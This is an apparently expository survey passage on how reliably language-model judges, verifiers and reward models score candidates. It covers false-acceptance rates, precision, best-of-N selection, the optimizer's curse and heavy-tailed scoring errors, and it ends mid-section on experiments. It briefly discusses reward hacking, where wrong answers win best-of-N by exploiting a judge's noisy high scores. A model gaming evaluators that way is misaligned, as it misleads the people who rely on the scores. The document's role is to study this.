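# How reliably language-model judges score strong and weak candidates

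## What evaluators do and what counts as an error

A neural evaluator is a model that grades the output of another model. It reads a candidate, such as an answer to a mathematics problem, a plan, or a record of a software agent's actions on a computer, and returns a score, a verdict or a ranking. People can also do this work, and for some tasks a program can do it by running tests or comparing an answer with a key. But people are slow and expensive, and most questions that users ask a language model have no answer key, so developers now use neural evaluators for much of the grading. The grades affect which of several answers a user sees, which model ranks first in a league table, and what a model learns to do in training.

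Evaluators' mistakes may affect good and bad work unequally. An examiner who takes five marks off every student doesn't change the class ranking, but one who is misled by fluent wrong answers does, and does the most harm when the class writes fluently.

The most visible use of such grades is in public benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, describes the nine tests behind its main index in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In one of them, HLE-Diamond, GPT-5.6 Luna marks open answers to 1,000 exam questions. In another, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare pairs of business deliverables on presentation and depth of analysis. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) use one evaluation method both to pick the best of several attempts by a coding agent and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to do more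 of whatever scores well.

### Judges, verifiers and reward models

A judge is an ordinary language model with grading instructions in its prompt. Kwok and colleagues prompt the model to act as an expert reviewer, show it a task and two records of attempts at the task, and ask it to score each attempt with a whole number from 1 (incorrect) through 10 (borderline) to 20 (correct).

A verifier accepts or rejects a proposed answer. For example, it should reject "398" as the answer to "What is 17 × 24?", since the product is 408. The verifiers studied in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) are also language models. Each one writes out its reasoning about a proposed solution without seeing the true answer, then finishes with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

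A reward model is a network that takes a question and a candidate reply and outputs one number. It is trained on pairs of replies in which somebody has marked one as better, and it learns to give that reply the higher number. Two replies to the same question might score 2.1 and −0.4. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that a reward model usually gives no explanation in words, and that its criteria are whatever its training data happened to contain.

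These kinds overlap. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models, includes one that asks a language model whether a response is good and takes the log-probability of the answer "YES" as the score. Conversely, setting a pass mark turns any score into a verdict. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Kwok and colleagues call their system a verifier although it produces graded scores, and some authors also use the word for unit tests and majority votes, which involve no neural grader.

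Evaluators of any kind can be used in three ways: to score one candidate (pointwise), choose between two (pairwise), or rank several (listwise). In *RMGAP*'s listwise version, the model receives four responses in shuffled order and ranks them. If it returns B, D, A, C, then B gets 4 points, D 3, A 2 and C 1. Pairwise choices can also be combined into a ranking by a vote or a tournament, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes.

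A pairwise choice doesn't show whether either candidate is good, so a teacher or anyone applying a pass mark needs single scores. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes this point about grading students' mathematics. However, single scores are coarse. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line, Kwok and colleagues found that a standard judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons. Pairwise questions produce fewer ties but require more judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. For example, 20 candidates make 190 pairs.

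### Four meanings of quality

We need to define "strong" before we can ask whether evaluators do worse on weak or strong candidates. The literature uses at least four definitions, and a result based on one may not hold for the others.

The simplest thing an evaluator can judge is whether a particular answer is correct. If the problem has a known solution, correctness depends only on the answer, regardless of who produced it.

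A candidate can also be called strong because its generator, the model that produced it, is strong. Zhou and colleagues measure a generator's strength by its pass rate, which is the share of correct answers among 64 draws per problem, averaged over a set of problems. A strong generator still produces some wrong answers, and much confusion about evaluators arises because these count as strong candidates by this measure but are bad ones when judged by correctness.

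Zhou and colleagues define a problem's difficulty as the average pass rate across fifteen models, so a high figure means an easy problem. A generator's overall pass rate can hide large differences in difficulty between problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average pass rate of 27% on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard for the model, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

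Last comes a candidate's place among its rivals for the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, has a small example. Four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge who gives all four the same high mark has not been far wrong about any of them, yet choosing by its marks amounts to drawing lots, with an expected quality of about 0.74 where 0.90 was available. The same judge could show a healthy correlation with the truth over thousands of prompts, simply by giving high marks on prompts where every candidate is good and low marks where every candidate is poor. Landesberg accordingly splits each score into the average for its prompt and the candidate's deviation from that average. Only the deviations help anybody choose. (They are also harder to measure well, since a correlation falls when the candidates under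 comparison are all of similar quality, an effect known as range restriction.)

### Error rates, and why two natural questions get opposite answers

A verifier can reject a correct candidate or accept a wrong one, so two rates are needed to describe its reliability. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Papers often call these the true and false positive rates, or report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false acceptance rate. The rates of the two kinds of error can differ widely. In Iyengar's figures for eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the judges accepted on average 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones.

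Both rates start from the truth and ask what the verifier does. Somebody who receives an accepted answer stands at the other end, and wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is precision, the share of accepted candidates that are in fact correct. Write *p* for the share of the generator's answers that are right, *t* for the true acceptance rate and *f* for the false acceptance rate. Then

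precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Precision is the fraction of accepted answers that are right, so it depends on the generator, through *p*, as well as on the verifier.

Take two generators and one verifier. The weak generator is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 30% of its errors. The strong one is right 90% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of its errors. In both cases the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers. For every 1,000 answers:

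| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 300 | 900 |
| Right and accepted | 270 | 810 |
| Wrong answers | 700 | 100 |
| Wrong and accepted | 210 | 80 |
| All accepted | 480 | 890 |
| Wrong, as a share of accepted | 44% | 9% |

The verifier accepts 80% of the strong generator's errors, a far higher share than it accepts from the weak generator. Yet nearly half of the weak generator's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 9% of the strong generator's. This is because the weak generator makes 700 errors and the strong generator only 100. To bring the weak generator's figure down to 9%, the verifier would have to accept fewer than 4% of the weak generator's errors.

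The false acceptance rates in the example are realistic. When Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as a verifier, it accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

The formula is easier to interpret in odds. Before any check, the odds that an answer is right are *p*/(1 − *p*), and acceptance multiplies them by *t*/*f*. The multiplier is 3 for the weak generator but only 1.125 for the strong one, so nearly all the confidence that an accepted answer from the strong generator deserves comes from the generator's own accuracy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as precision minus the generator's accuracy. If a generator keeps producing new answers until the verifier accepts one, the chance that the accepted answer is right approaches the precision, so the gain is the improvement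 in accuracy from checking. Here it is 26 percentage points for the weak generator and one point for the strong one.

Whether the verifier appears to do better on the weak or the strong generator also depends on which summary figure a paper reports. Its plain accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct, is 76% on the weak generator and 83% on the strong one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, is 80% on the weak generator and 55% on the strong one. The verifier rejects 110 of the strong generator's answers, and 90 of those are right.

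### Ranking and best-of-N

When an evaluator gives scores, we can measure how well it ranks candidates without setting a pass mark. The rank AUC is the probability that a correct candidate scores above a wrong one from the same set, with a tie counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kwok and colleagues report a measure of this kind for attempts at the same Terminal-Bench task. It rose from 73.1% to 77.5% when they replaced the judge's single most likely score with an average of twenty possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

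An evaluator's rank AUC can depend on whether the candidates being compared come from the same set. On SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, Iyengar found a rank AUC of 0.79 for attempts pooled across all bugs and 0.75 for attempts at the same bug. The pooled figure partly reflects the evaluator's tendency to give higher scores to attempts at easier bugs, which doesn't help someone choose between two fixes for the same bug.

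The usual way to choose is best-of-N, which draws N candidates for one prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Much of its appeal is that it needs no further training of the generator. Its results depend on how the evaluator behaves near the top of the score distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of that distribution. Rank AUC averages over the whole distribution. Suppose right answers score 8 and 5, and wrong ones 6 and 3. The rank AUC is 0.75, and best-of-N picks a right answer. If a single right answer scores 8 and wrong ones score 9, 5, 4 and 2, the rank AUC is still 0.75, but best-of-N picks a wrong answer.

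When questions differ in difficulty, precision pooled over all of them can also overstate how often an evaluator picks a right answer to each one. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment on 512 school mathematics questions with 32 sampled answers each, of which 20.9% were right. The experimenters took a reliable grader, flipped 10% of its verdicts at random and used the result for best-of-32. By the formula, about 70% of all the accepted answers in that pool are right, but the answer picked for each question was right only 53% of the time. Easy questions supply most of the correct answers in the pool, but best-of-32 picks one answer per question, whether the question is easy or hard. In addition, 23% of the questions had no right answer among their 32 samples.

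### Scatter and severity

The simplest errors are random flips, or scatter, which favor no direction and would come out differently on another try. Severity and leniency are biases that persist when the judge is asked again. A severe judge marks everything low, and a lenient one marks everything high.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000. The most severe and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, but every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. Scoring each essay again and averaging made a judge's marks steadier but no more accurate. Adjusting each judge against a sample of essays with human marks did help. In the worst case, it reduced the share of wrongly failed essays at a pass mark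 from 56% to 10%.

The effect of each kind of error depends on how the scores are used. A uniform shift doesn't affect best-of-N selection with a single judge, because all the candidates' scores move together. With a pass mark, it raises or lowers both the true and false acceptance rates. Scatter makes selection worse by pushing those two rates towards each other. In the experiment with flipped verdicts, the success rate of best-of-32 fell from 77% with no verdicts flipped to 29% with 30% flipped, and with 50% flipped it was no better than picking at random. Changing the judge can also shift all the scores in a league table. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its grader models in August, scores rose slightly and rankings stayed largely the same, which is roughly what a small common shift would produce.

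Researchers have borrowed tools from educational testing to pull these parts of a score apart. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, estimate how much of the variation in a judge's scores reflects real differences between candidates; a reliability of 0.7 means that 30% is measurement error. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model to ratings of summaries in which the log-odds of giving the next higher mark equal

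quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − difficulty of that step on the scale.

The model gives each rater one severity value, which applies to excellent and terrible summaries alike. If a judge is more lenient toward poor summaries, the model has no term for this, so the leniency ends up in the residuals, the part of the ratings that the model fails to predict.

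These errors depend on the candidate, so they differ from both random scatter and uniform severity. In the school mathematics experiment, a grader that checked only the format of an answer was perfectly consistent, but best-of-32 selection with it succeeded 21.3% of the time, about the same as with a coin flip. Iyengar's eight judges had a milder form of this problem. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six judges, far more than if the judges' mistakes were independent and every wrong answer were equally easy to catch.

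## The mathematics of choosing the highest-scored candidate

Even if an evaluator's errors average zero for every candidate, the highest score in a set will tend to be too high, because candidates whose scores err upward are more likely to come first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three projects are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error. With 30 such projects, the average is about 2 (*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*).

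The curse weakens when the projects' true values are further apart, because estimation errors then change the winner less often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three projects with evenly spaced true values. If neighbors are one error standard deviation apart, the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, and the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time. (The original paper printed 0.22 because of a simulation mistake.) If neighbors are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. One generator's answers to the same prompt are often close in quality, so the curse tends to be strong in best-of-N selection.

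### When quality and error are both normally distributed

The size of the effect is easy to calculate when quality and error are both normally distributed. Suppose the candidates for a prompt have a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the quality plus an independent error with the same mean and standard deviation. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and their correlation with quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Quality accounts for half of the variance in scores, so a candidate that scores *s* has an expected quality of *s*/2.

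With 16 candidates, we need the average value of the largest of 16 standard normal draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives it exactly as an integral. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it as (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴. Both give 1.77. A perfect evaluator would pick a candidate with an average quality of 1.77. The imperfect one picks a candidate with an average score of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 and an average quality of half that, 1.25. The ratio of 1.25 to 1.77 is 0.71, the same as the correlation.

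This is no coincidence, and it doesn't depend on N. In the Gaussian case,

expected quality of the winner = average quality + *m* × *r* × *σ*,

where *m* is the average of the largest of N standard normal draws, *r* is the correlation of score with quality, and *σ* is the standard deviation of quality. A perfect evaluator has *r* = 1, so an imperfect one achieves a share *r* of the possible gain over a random choice. This share is the evaluator's recovery. Animal breeders have long used the same rule to predict how much a herd will improve if they breed only from the animals with the best records. Dekkers, in *Deterministic Models for EBV*, calls it the breeder's equation.

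| Candidates | Quality of the best candidate | Quality of the winner | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 3.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 4.58 |

As the number of candidates, N, increases, the winner's quality keeps rising, but more and more slowly, and its score overstates its quality by a growing amount. A better evaluator can greatly reduce the number of candidates needed. With 16 candidates, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.90 improves the choice as much as increasing the number of candidates to 50.

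Smith and Winkler correct for the curse with a Bayesian adjustment that combines each estimate with prior knowledge about the candidates, pulling it towards the average. In this example, the adjustment halves every score. The winner's adjusted score then no longer overestimates its quality on average, but the same candidate wins because halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged. The adjustment changes the choice only when we know that some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one candidate scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 1.6 with an error variance of 0.25. Their adjusted scores are 1.0 and 1.28, so the second candidate should win.

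The rule that recovery equals correlation needs expected quality to rise linearly with the score, and scores and quality to have distributions of the same shape, though not necessarily normal ones. Both conditions fail when an answer can only be right or wrong. Linearity also fails if high scores indicate less quality than they should, which is the main concern in the rest of this section. The rule also needs *r* to be the correlation among candidates for the same prompt, not the pooled correlation that misleads in Landesberg's example.

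### The quantile identity

We can drop the assumption of normality by describing the evaluator with a curve instead of a single correlation. We replace each score with its quantile *u*, the share of the generator's candidates for that prompt that would score lower. Q(*u*) is then the average true quality of candidates at quantile *u*. If answers are either right or wrong, Q(0.9) is the share of answers at the 90th percentile that are right.

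A candidate at quantile *u* outscores one random rival with probability *u*, and it outscores N − 1 independent rivals with probability *u*ᴺ⁻¹. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, and their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding up the possibilities gives the expected quality of the winner, V(N):

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(*u*) N *u*ᴺ⁻¹ d*u*.

Gui and colleagues describe this identity as standard and build their analysis on it. It shows that best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the scale without changing the order has no effect. The evaluator and the generator together fix the curve Q, while the budget N determines only which part of the curve counts.

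With N candidates, the chance that the winner scores above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which rises from 4% for 4 candidates to 15% for 16, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256. A scoring fault confined to that top percentile can therefore go unnoticed in a test with few candidates but determine which one is chosen in a deployment with many.

For example, suppose that 40% of the answers in the lower half of the scores are right, along with 60% of those between the median and the 99th percentile. In the top 1%, only 10% are right because the judge gives very high scores to some type of polished wrong answer. A random answer is then right 49.5% of the time. Best-of-5 raises this to 57%, but best-of-64 is right only 36% of the time, well below a random choice. If 60% of the answers in the top 1% were right, best-of-64 would be right 60% of the time, although the overall share of right answers would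 rise by only half a percentage point.

The identity also gives the value of one more candidate. A new candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and the change in expected quality then depends on how much the curve rises or falls between the two. Gui and colleagues show that

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ *u*ᴺ(1 − *u*) dQ(*u*).

Here *u*ᴺ(1 − *u*) is the probability that all N existing candidates fall below *u* and the new one falls above it. This probability is largest at *u* = N/(N + 1), so the effect of adding a 65th candidate depends mostly on the curve around the 98.5th percentile.

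From this they prove that the graph of V(N) can't have more turns than the curve Q, though it can have fewer. If expected quality never falls as scores rise, adding candidates never lowers V(N). If expected quality rises to a peak and then falls, V(N) either does the same or falls from the start, so the first N at which another candidate doesn't help is the best N.

When researchers draw N candidates at random from a stored set of K, the candidate ranked *j*-th from the bottom by score is the highest-scored one drawn with probability C(*j* − 1, N − 1)/C(K, N), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If they know each candidate's quality, they can therefore calculate the expected quality of the highest-scored candidate exactly for every N up to K, without simulating any draws.

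Two of the identity's assumptions matter in practice. The candidates must be independent draws from the same generator, which isn't true if the generator revises its answers after seeing their scores. The scores must also be continuous. If a judge gives many candidates the same score and we break ties at random, the identity holds for a curve that is flat across each group of tied candidates. We can also average the curve over prompts, but the average may have several turns even when each prompt's curve has only one. For instance, easy prompts might peak at a small N and hard ones at a large N, and the stopping rule can then fail.

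### With an accept-or-reject verifier, accuracy levels off at precision

An accept-or-reject verifier has the simplest possible curve, with one level for rejected candidates and another for accepted ones. Best-of-N then means picking at random among the accepted candidates, or among all N if the verifier rejects everything. Let *q* be the share of candidates that the verifier accepts. The upper level of the curve is the verifier's precision, and the identity becomes

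V(N) = precision × [1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ] + *w* × (1 − *q*)ᴺ,

where *w* is the share of rejected candidates that are in fact right. The term (1 − *q*)ᴺ, the chance that the verifier rejects all N, soon becomes negligible. After that, more candidates only add to a pool of accepted answers in which the share of right ones stays the same.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and concludes that a verifier's accuracy has a ceiling below 100% if it accepts some wrong answers but never rejects a right one. If it instead rejects some right answers but never accepts a wrong one, accuracy still rises to 100%, but more slowly.

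Their paper also gives realistic rates for process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps and 69% of incorrect ones, while GenPRM-7B accepted 52% and 26%. If two verifiers judged whole answers at these rates, and the generator was right 30% of the time, the formula would give the following accuracies.

| Candidates | Verifier accepts 95% of right and 69% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 52% of right and 26% of wrong answers |
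|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 35% | 35% |
| 4 | 37% | 42% |
| 16 | 37% | 46% |

The lenient verifier, Qwen-PRM-7B, stops improving after four candidates. The strict one, GenPRM-7B, rejects nearly half of the correct answers but still ends up nine points ahead. The summary score that Agrawal and colleagues report ranks them in the opposite order, with 65.5 for Qwen-PRM-7B and 50.5 for GenPRM-7B.

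False rejections lower the ceiling when a verifier also makes false acceptances, as real verifiers do. The theorem covers each kind of error only on its own. For a verifier with true acceptance rate *t* and false acceptance rate *f*, the odds that the chosen answer is right level off at the generator's own odds multiplied by *t*/*f*, so halving *t* lowers the ceiling exactly as much as doubling *f*. The strict verifier has the higher ceiling because its ratio is 2.0, against 1.4 for the lenient one.

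The ceiling must be calculated separately for each prompt, because precision pooled across prompts can overstate it, as it did in the school mathematics experiment. If the generator keeps repeating one wrong answer that the verifier accepts, the ceiling for that prompt can be little higher than the generator's own accuracy.

Accuracy has a similar ceiling when the judge uses a fixed scale. Once N is so large that several candidates usually score 20 out of 20, the choice among them is random, and accuracy levels off at the share of those candidates that are correct.

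### What an extreme score is worth

A continuous scale has no maximum score, so the outcome depends on how Q changes as scores rise without limit. Gui and colleagues first consider the case where the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality is bounded above and below.

If right answers have quality 1 and wrong answers have quality 0, a score of *s* contains an error of *s* − 1 when the answer is right and *s* when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, seeing the score multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the ratio of the error's probability density at *s* − 1 to its density at *s*. This ratio corresponds to *t*/*f* for the verifier. At high scores, it depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

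The table shows the chance that an answer is right, given its score, when half of all answers are right. The three error distributions are the Gaussian, the Laplace (whose density falls exponentially on both sides) and Student's t with three degrees of freedom (a standard heavy-tailed distribution), each with a scale of 1.

| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
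| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so an extreme score is strong evidence of a right answer. With Laplace errors, each extra unit makes an error *e* times rarer, so all scores above 1 are equally strong evidence. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as common as one of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of whether the answer is right.

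Gui and colleagues turn this into a general result. Let *λ* be the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls, far out in the upper tail. If *λ* grows without limit, as it does for Gaussian errors, best-of-N approaches the highest quality the generator can produce. If *λ* settles at a positive number, the winner's quality levels off at

E[*R* e^(*λR*)] / E[e^(*λR*)],

where *R* is the quality of a random candidate and E denotes an average. This is the average quality after giving better candidates extra weight, so it lies above a random choice and below the best. If *λ* falls to zero, which happens with heavy tails, the winner's expected quality returns to that of a random choice. Any gain at a moderate N is then temporary, and there must be a best N.

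The error distribution also affects how quickly accuracy approaches its limit as N grows. With Gaussian errors and right-or-wrong answers, the failure rate goes to zero more slowly than any power of N, so near-perfect selection requires a very large N. With Laplace errors, accuracy levels off quickly, and adding more candidates after that doesn't help. With Student's t errors, accuracy falls back to that of a random choice faster when the tails are heavier. When half of the answers are right, the best N is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and between 22 and 24 for five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes these values but reduces the gain at the best N.

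They also find exactly which error distributions make it safe to add candidates. If the logarithm of the error density is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, adding candidates never hurts, whatever the distribution of quality. For any other error density of the kind they study, some distribution of quality makes expected quality fall as the score rises, at least over part of the range.

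When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, a high correlation between score and quality delays the decline in the winner's quality as candidates are added, but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with Student's t errors with 2.5 degrees of freedom, the winner's quality peaked at 12 candidates when the correlation was 0.5 and at 32 when it was 0.95. By 512 candidates, it had fallen from its peak by 0.50 standard deviations of quality at the lower correlation and 0.30 at the higher.

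Heavy-tailed errors can also be very rare. Suppose an evaluator's errors are Gaussian except for one candidate in 10,000, whose error comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. With 100 candidates, the chance of including even one such candidate is 1%, so the usual test would almost always miss the problem. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and as N grows further, candidates with heavy-tailed errors dominate the top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues prove that no test with a limited number of candidates can rule out a fall at larger N, because two evaluators can look almost identical up to that number and then diverge completely.

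A test can't exclude this kind of failure, but that doesn't show that real evaluators fail this way. Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare on real sets of answers and occurred only in code generation.

The assumption of independent, additive error also describes many judges poorly. A judge that marks from 1 to 20 can't overrate the best answer by much, because the scale stops at 20. For right-or-wrong answers, the assumption isn't needed. The odds that an answer with a given score is right always equal the prior odds times the ratio of that score's density among right answers to its density among wrong ones. Anyone with graded examples can estimate this ratio directly at the top of the scale.

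### When the size of the error depends on quality

So far the errors have been equally large for good and bad candidates. When they aren't, the reassuring result for Gaussian errors can reverse.

Suppose half of all answers are right, and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4 for wrong answers. An answer that scores 2 has a 70% chance of being right, but an answer that scores 5 has only a 22% chance. This is because a score of 5 is four standard deviations above the mean for right answers but only 3.6 above the mean for wrong answers, whose standard deviation is larger.

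Gui and colleagues prove the general version. Let the error for a candidate of quality *r* be Gaussian with standard deviation *σ*(*r*), and suppose that *σ* is largest at a single quality level. Then as N grows, the winner's expected quality approaches that level. The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability density of a score *s*, which contains the terms

−*s*²/(2*σ*(*r*)²) + *sr*/*σ*(*r*)².

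Quality affects only the term that grows with *s*, while the size of the error affects the term that grows with *s*². The squared term dominates at extreme scores, so the top candidates are those with the noisiest scores. When selecting from a very large set, best-of-N therefore ends up choosing the worst candidates if the evaluator is noisiest on them, and drifts towards middling candidates if it is noisiest on those. It works well if the evaluator is noisiest on the best candidates.

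The results of best-of-N therefore depend heavily on which candidates the evaluator scores unreliably. In the simulations, quality ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 with an average of 0, and errors on the worst candidates were about seven times as large as those on the best. With an overall correlation of 0.5, the winner's quality peaked at 4 candidates. By 512 candidates it had fallen by 1.94, more than the maximum quality of 1.73, so the winner was worse than a random choice. With a correlation of 0.8, quality peaked at 32 candidates and then fell by 0.60, even though the evaluator's rank accuracy was a respectable 0.83. When the errors were instead largest on the best candidates, the winner's quality was highest at 512 candidates, the largest number tested, at every correlation.

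The result describes what happens as the number of candidates grows without limit, and the effect may take very many candidates to appear. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the fall hadn't begun by 512 candidates. The result also assumes that the errors are largest at a single quality level. If they are instead proportional to the distance from average quality, they are equally large for the best and worst candidates, and the best then score highest because of their quality. Finally, the result concerns candidates for the same prompt, so finding that an evaluator is less accurate on one generator's answers than on another's isn't enough to predict which way best-of-N will drift.

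### The race between right and wrong answers

For right-or-wrong problems, there is a more intuitive way to reach similar conclusions. Among N answers from a generator with accuracy *p*, about *p*N are right. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest score among the right answers exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyze this comparison in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

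Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half of the time (a rank AUC above 0.5). When the number of candidates, N, is very large, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. If both distributions are Gaussian, accuracy rises at first if right answers have the higher mean score and falls if wrong answers do. At large N, it rises if right answers have the wider spread and falls if wrong answers do. Accuracy can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

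| | Right answers have the wider spread | Wrong answers have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers have the higher mean | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards 0% |

Yano and colleagues call the top-right pattern reward hacking, and it fits most of the reward-model scores they measured. It is also the most misleading of the four, since a test with a few candidates shows only the rise.

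To estimate when the fall begins, they use the fact that the largest of N Gaussian scores is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln N). Setting this equal for right and wrong answers and solving for N gives

*n*\* = exp( (gap in means)² / (2 × (gap in spreads)²) ).

In the example with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, the gap in means is 1.0, the gap in standard deviations is 0.4, and *n*\* = exp(3.125), or about 23. If the gap in standard deviations is 0.3 instead, *n*\* is about 260, and if it is 0.2, *n*\* is about 270,000. A small error in measuring the standard deviations can therefore change the advice from stopping at 23 candidates to setting no limit at all.

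Yano and colleagues say that *n*\* marks roughly where the best wrong score catches up with the best right score, not the exact point of highest accuracy. It agreed well with the best N in their simulations, but the two can differ considerably. For the same example, with half of the answers right, the quantile identity gives an accuracy of 50% with one candidate, a peak of 67% with about 7, 65% with 23, and about 37% with 1,000.

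The formula also leaves out *p*. A generator that is usually wrong produces many more wrong answers, which gives them more chances at a high score. Yano and colleagues describe a version that replaces N with the expected number of right answers on one side and wrong answers on the other, but they found that using it to decide when to stop sampling barely changed accuracy.

Even when an imperfect evaluator becomes almost certain to choose a right answer as the number of candidates, N, grows, its failure rate falls slowly. With a perfect checker, best-of-N fails only if all N answers are wrong, so the failure rate falls exponentially with N. If every prompt were equally hard, a generator that is right half of the time would fail on about one in a million prompts with 20 candidates. With an imperfect evaluator whose scores are Gaussian and more widely spread for right answers, the failure rate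 falls only as a power of N, apart from some slower-changing factors. If the spreads are equal, it falls more slowly still, which agrees with Gui and colleagues' result for Gaussian errors.

The analysis also qualifies the warning about heavy tails. A heavy upper tail in the overall scores is harmful only if it comes from wrong answers, and a plot of all the scores together doesn't show whether it does.

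The Gaussian formula is likely to fail where scores aren't Gaussian. Yano and colleagues' data includes the scores that a reward model called RAMO gave to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Right answers had a mean of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, and wrong ones had a mean of −4.0 and a variance of 1.4, which puts *n*\* at about 22. But both distributions had a long tail of low scores, so much of the extra variance of the wrong answers may come from answers that scored too low to ever be chosen. In that case the formula predicts a fall too early, or one that never happens.

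## Experiments with answers known to be right or wrong

The most direct way to find out which candidates a verifier scores unreliably is to give it answers to questions with known solutions and count how many right and wrong answers it accepts. Zhou and colleagues did this with 15 models, each serving as both generator and verifier, for a total of 225 pairings. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the fifteenth was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

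The questions came from 12 benchmarks. They included 2,347 mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions, and 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Another 901 multiple-choice questions tested logic, close reading and graduate-level science. Every model answered every question 64 times. A program compared each final answer with the answer key. When it found no match, other programs and two language models with access to the key checked whether the answer was equivalent.

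For the verification test, the experimenters drew eight of each model's 64 answers to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible. This balance would distort precision but not the two acceptance rates, because one is calculated only from right answers and the other only from wrong ones.

Strong and weak generators also fail on different problems, so a simple comparison of how often judges accept their wrong answers would partly reflect differences between the problems. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared false acceptance rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer per generator for each problem. They compared true acceptance rates on problems that every generator had solved at least once.

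### Hard questions and rejected right answers

Verifiers rejected a larger share of right answers when the problems were harder. Zhou and colleagues divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, measured by the 15 models' average pass rate. In all three subject areas, the share of right answers that verifiers accepted rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest. The share of wrong answers they accepted showed no consistent trend.

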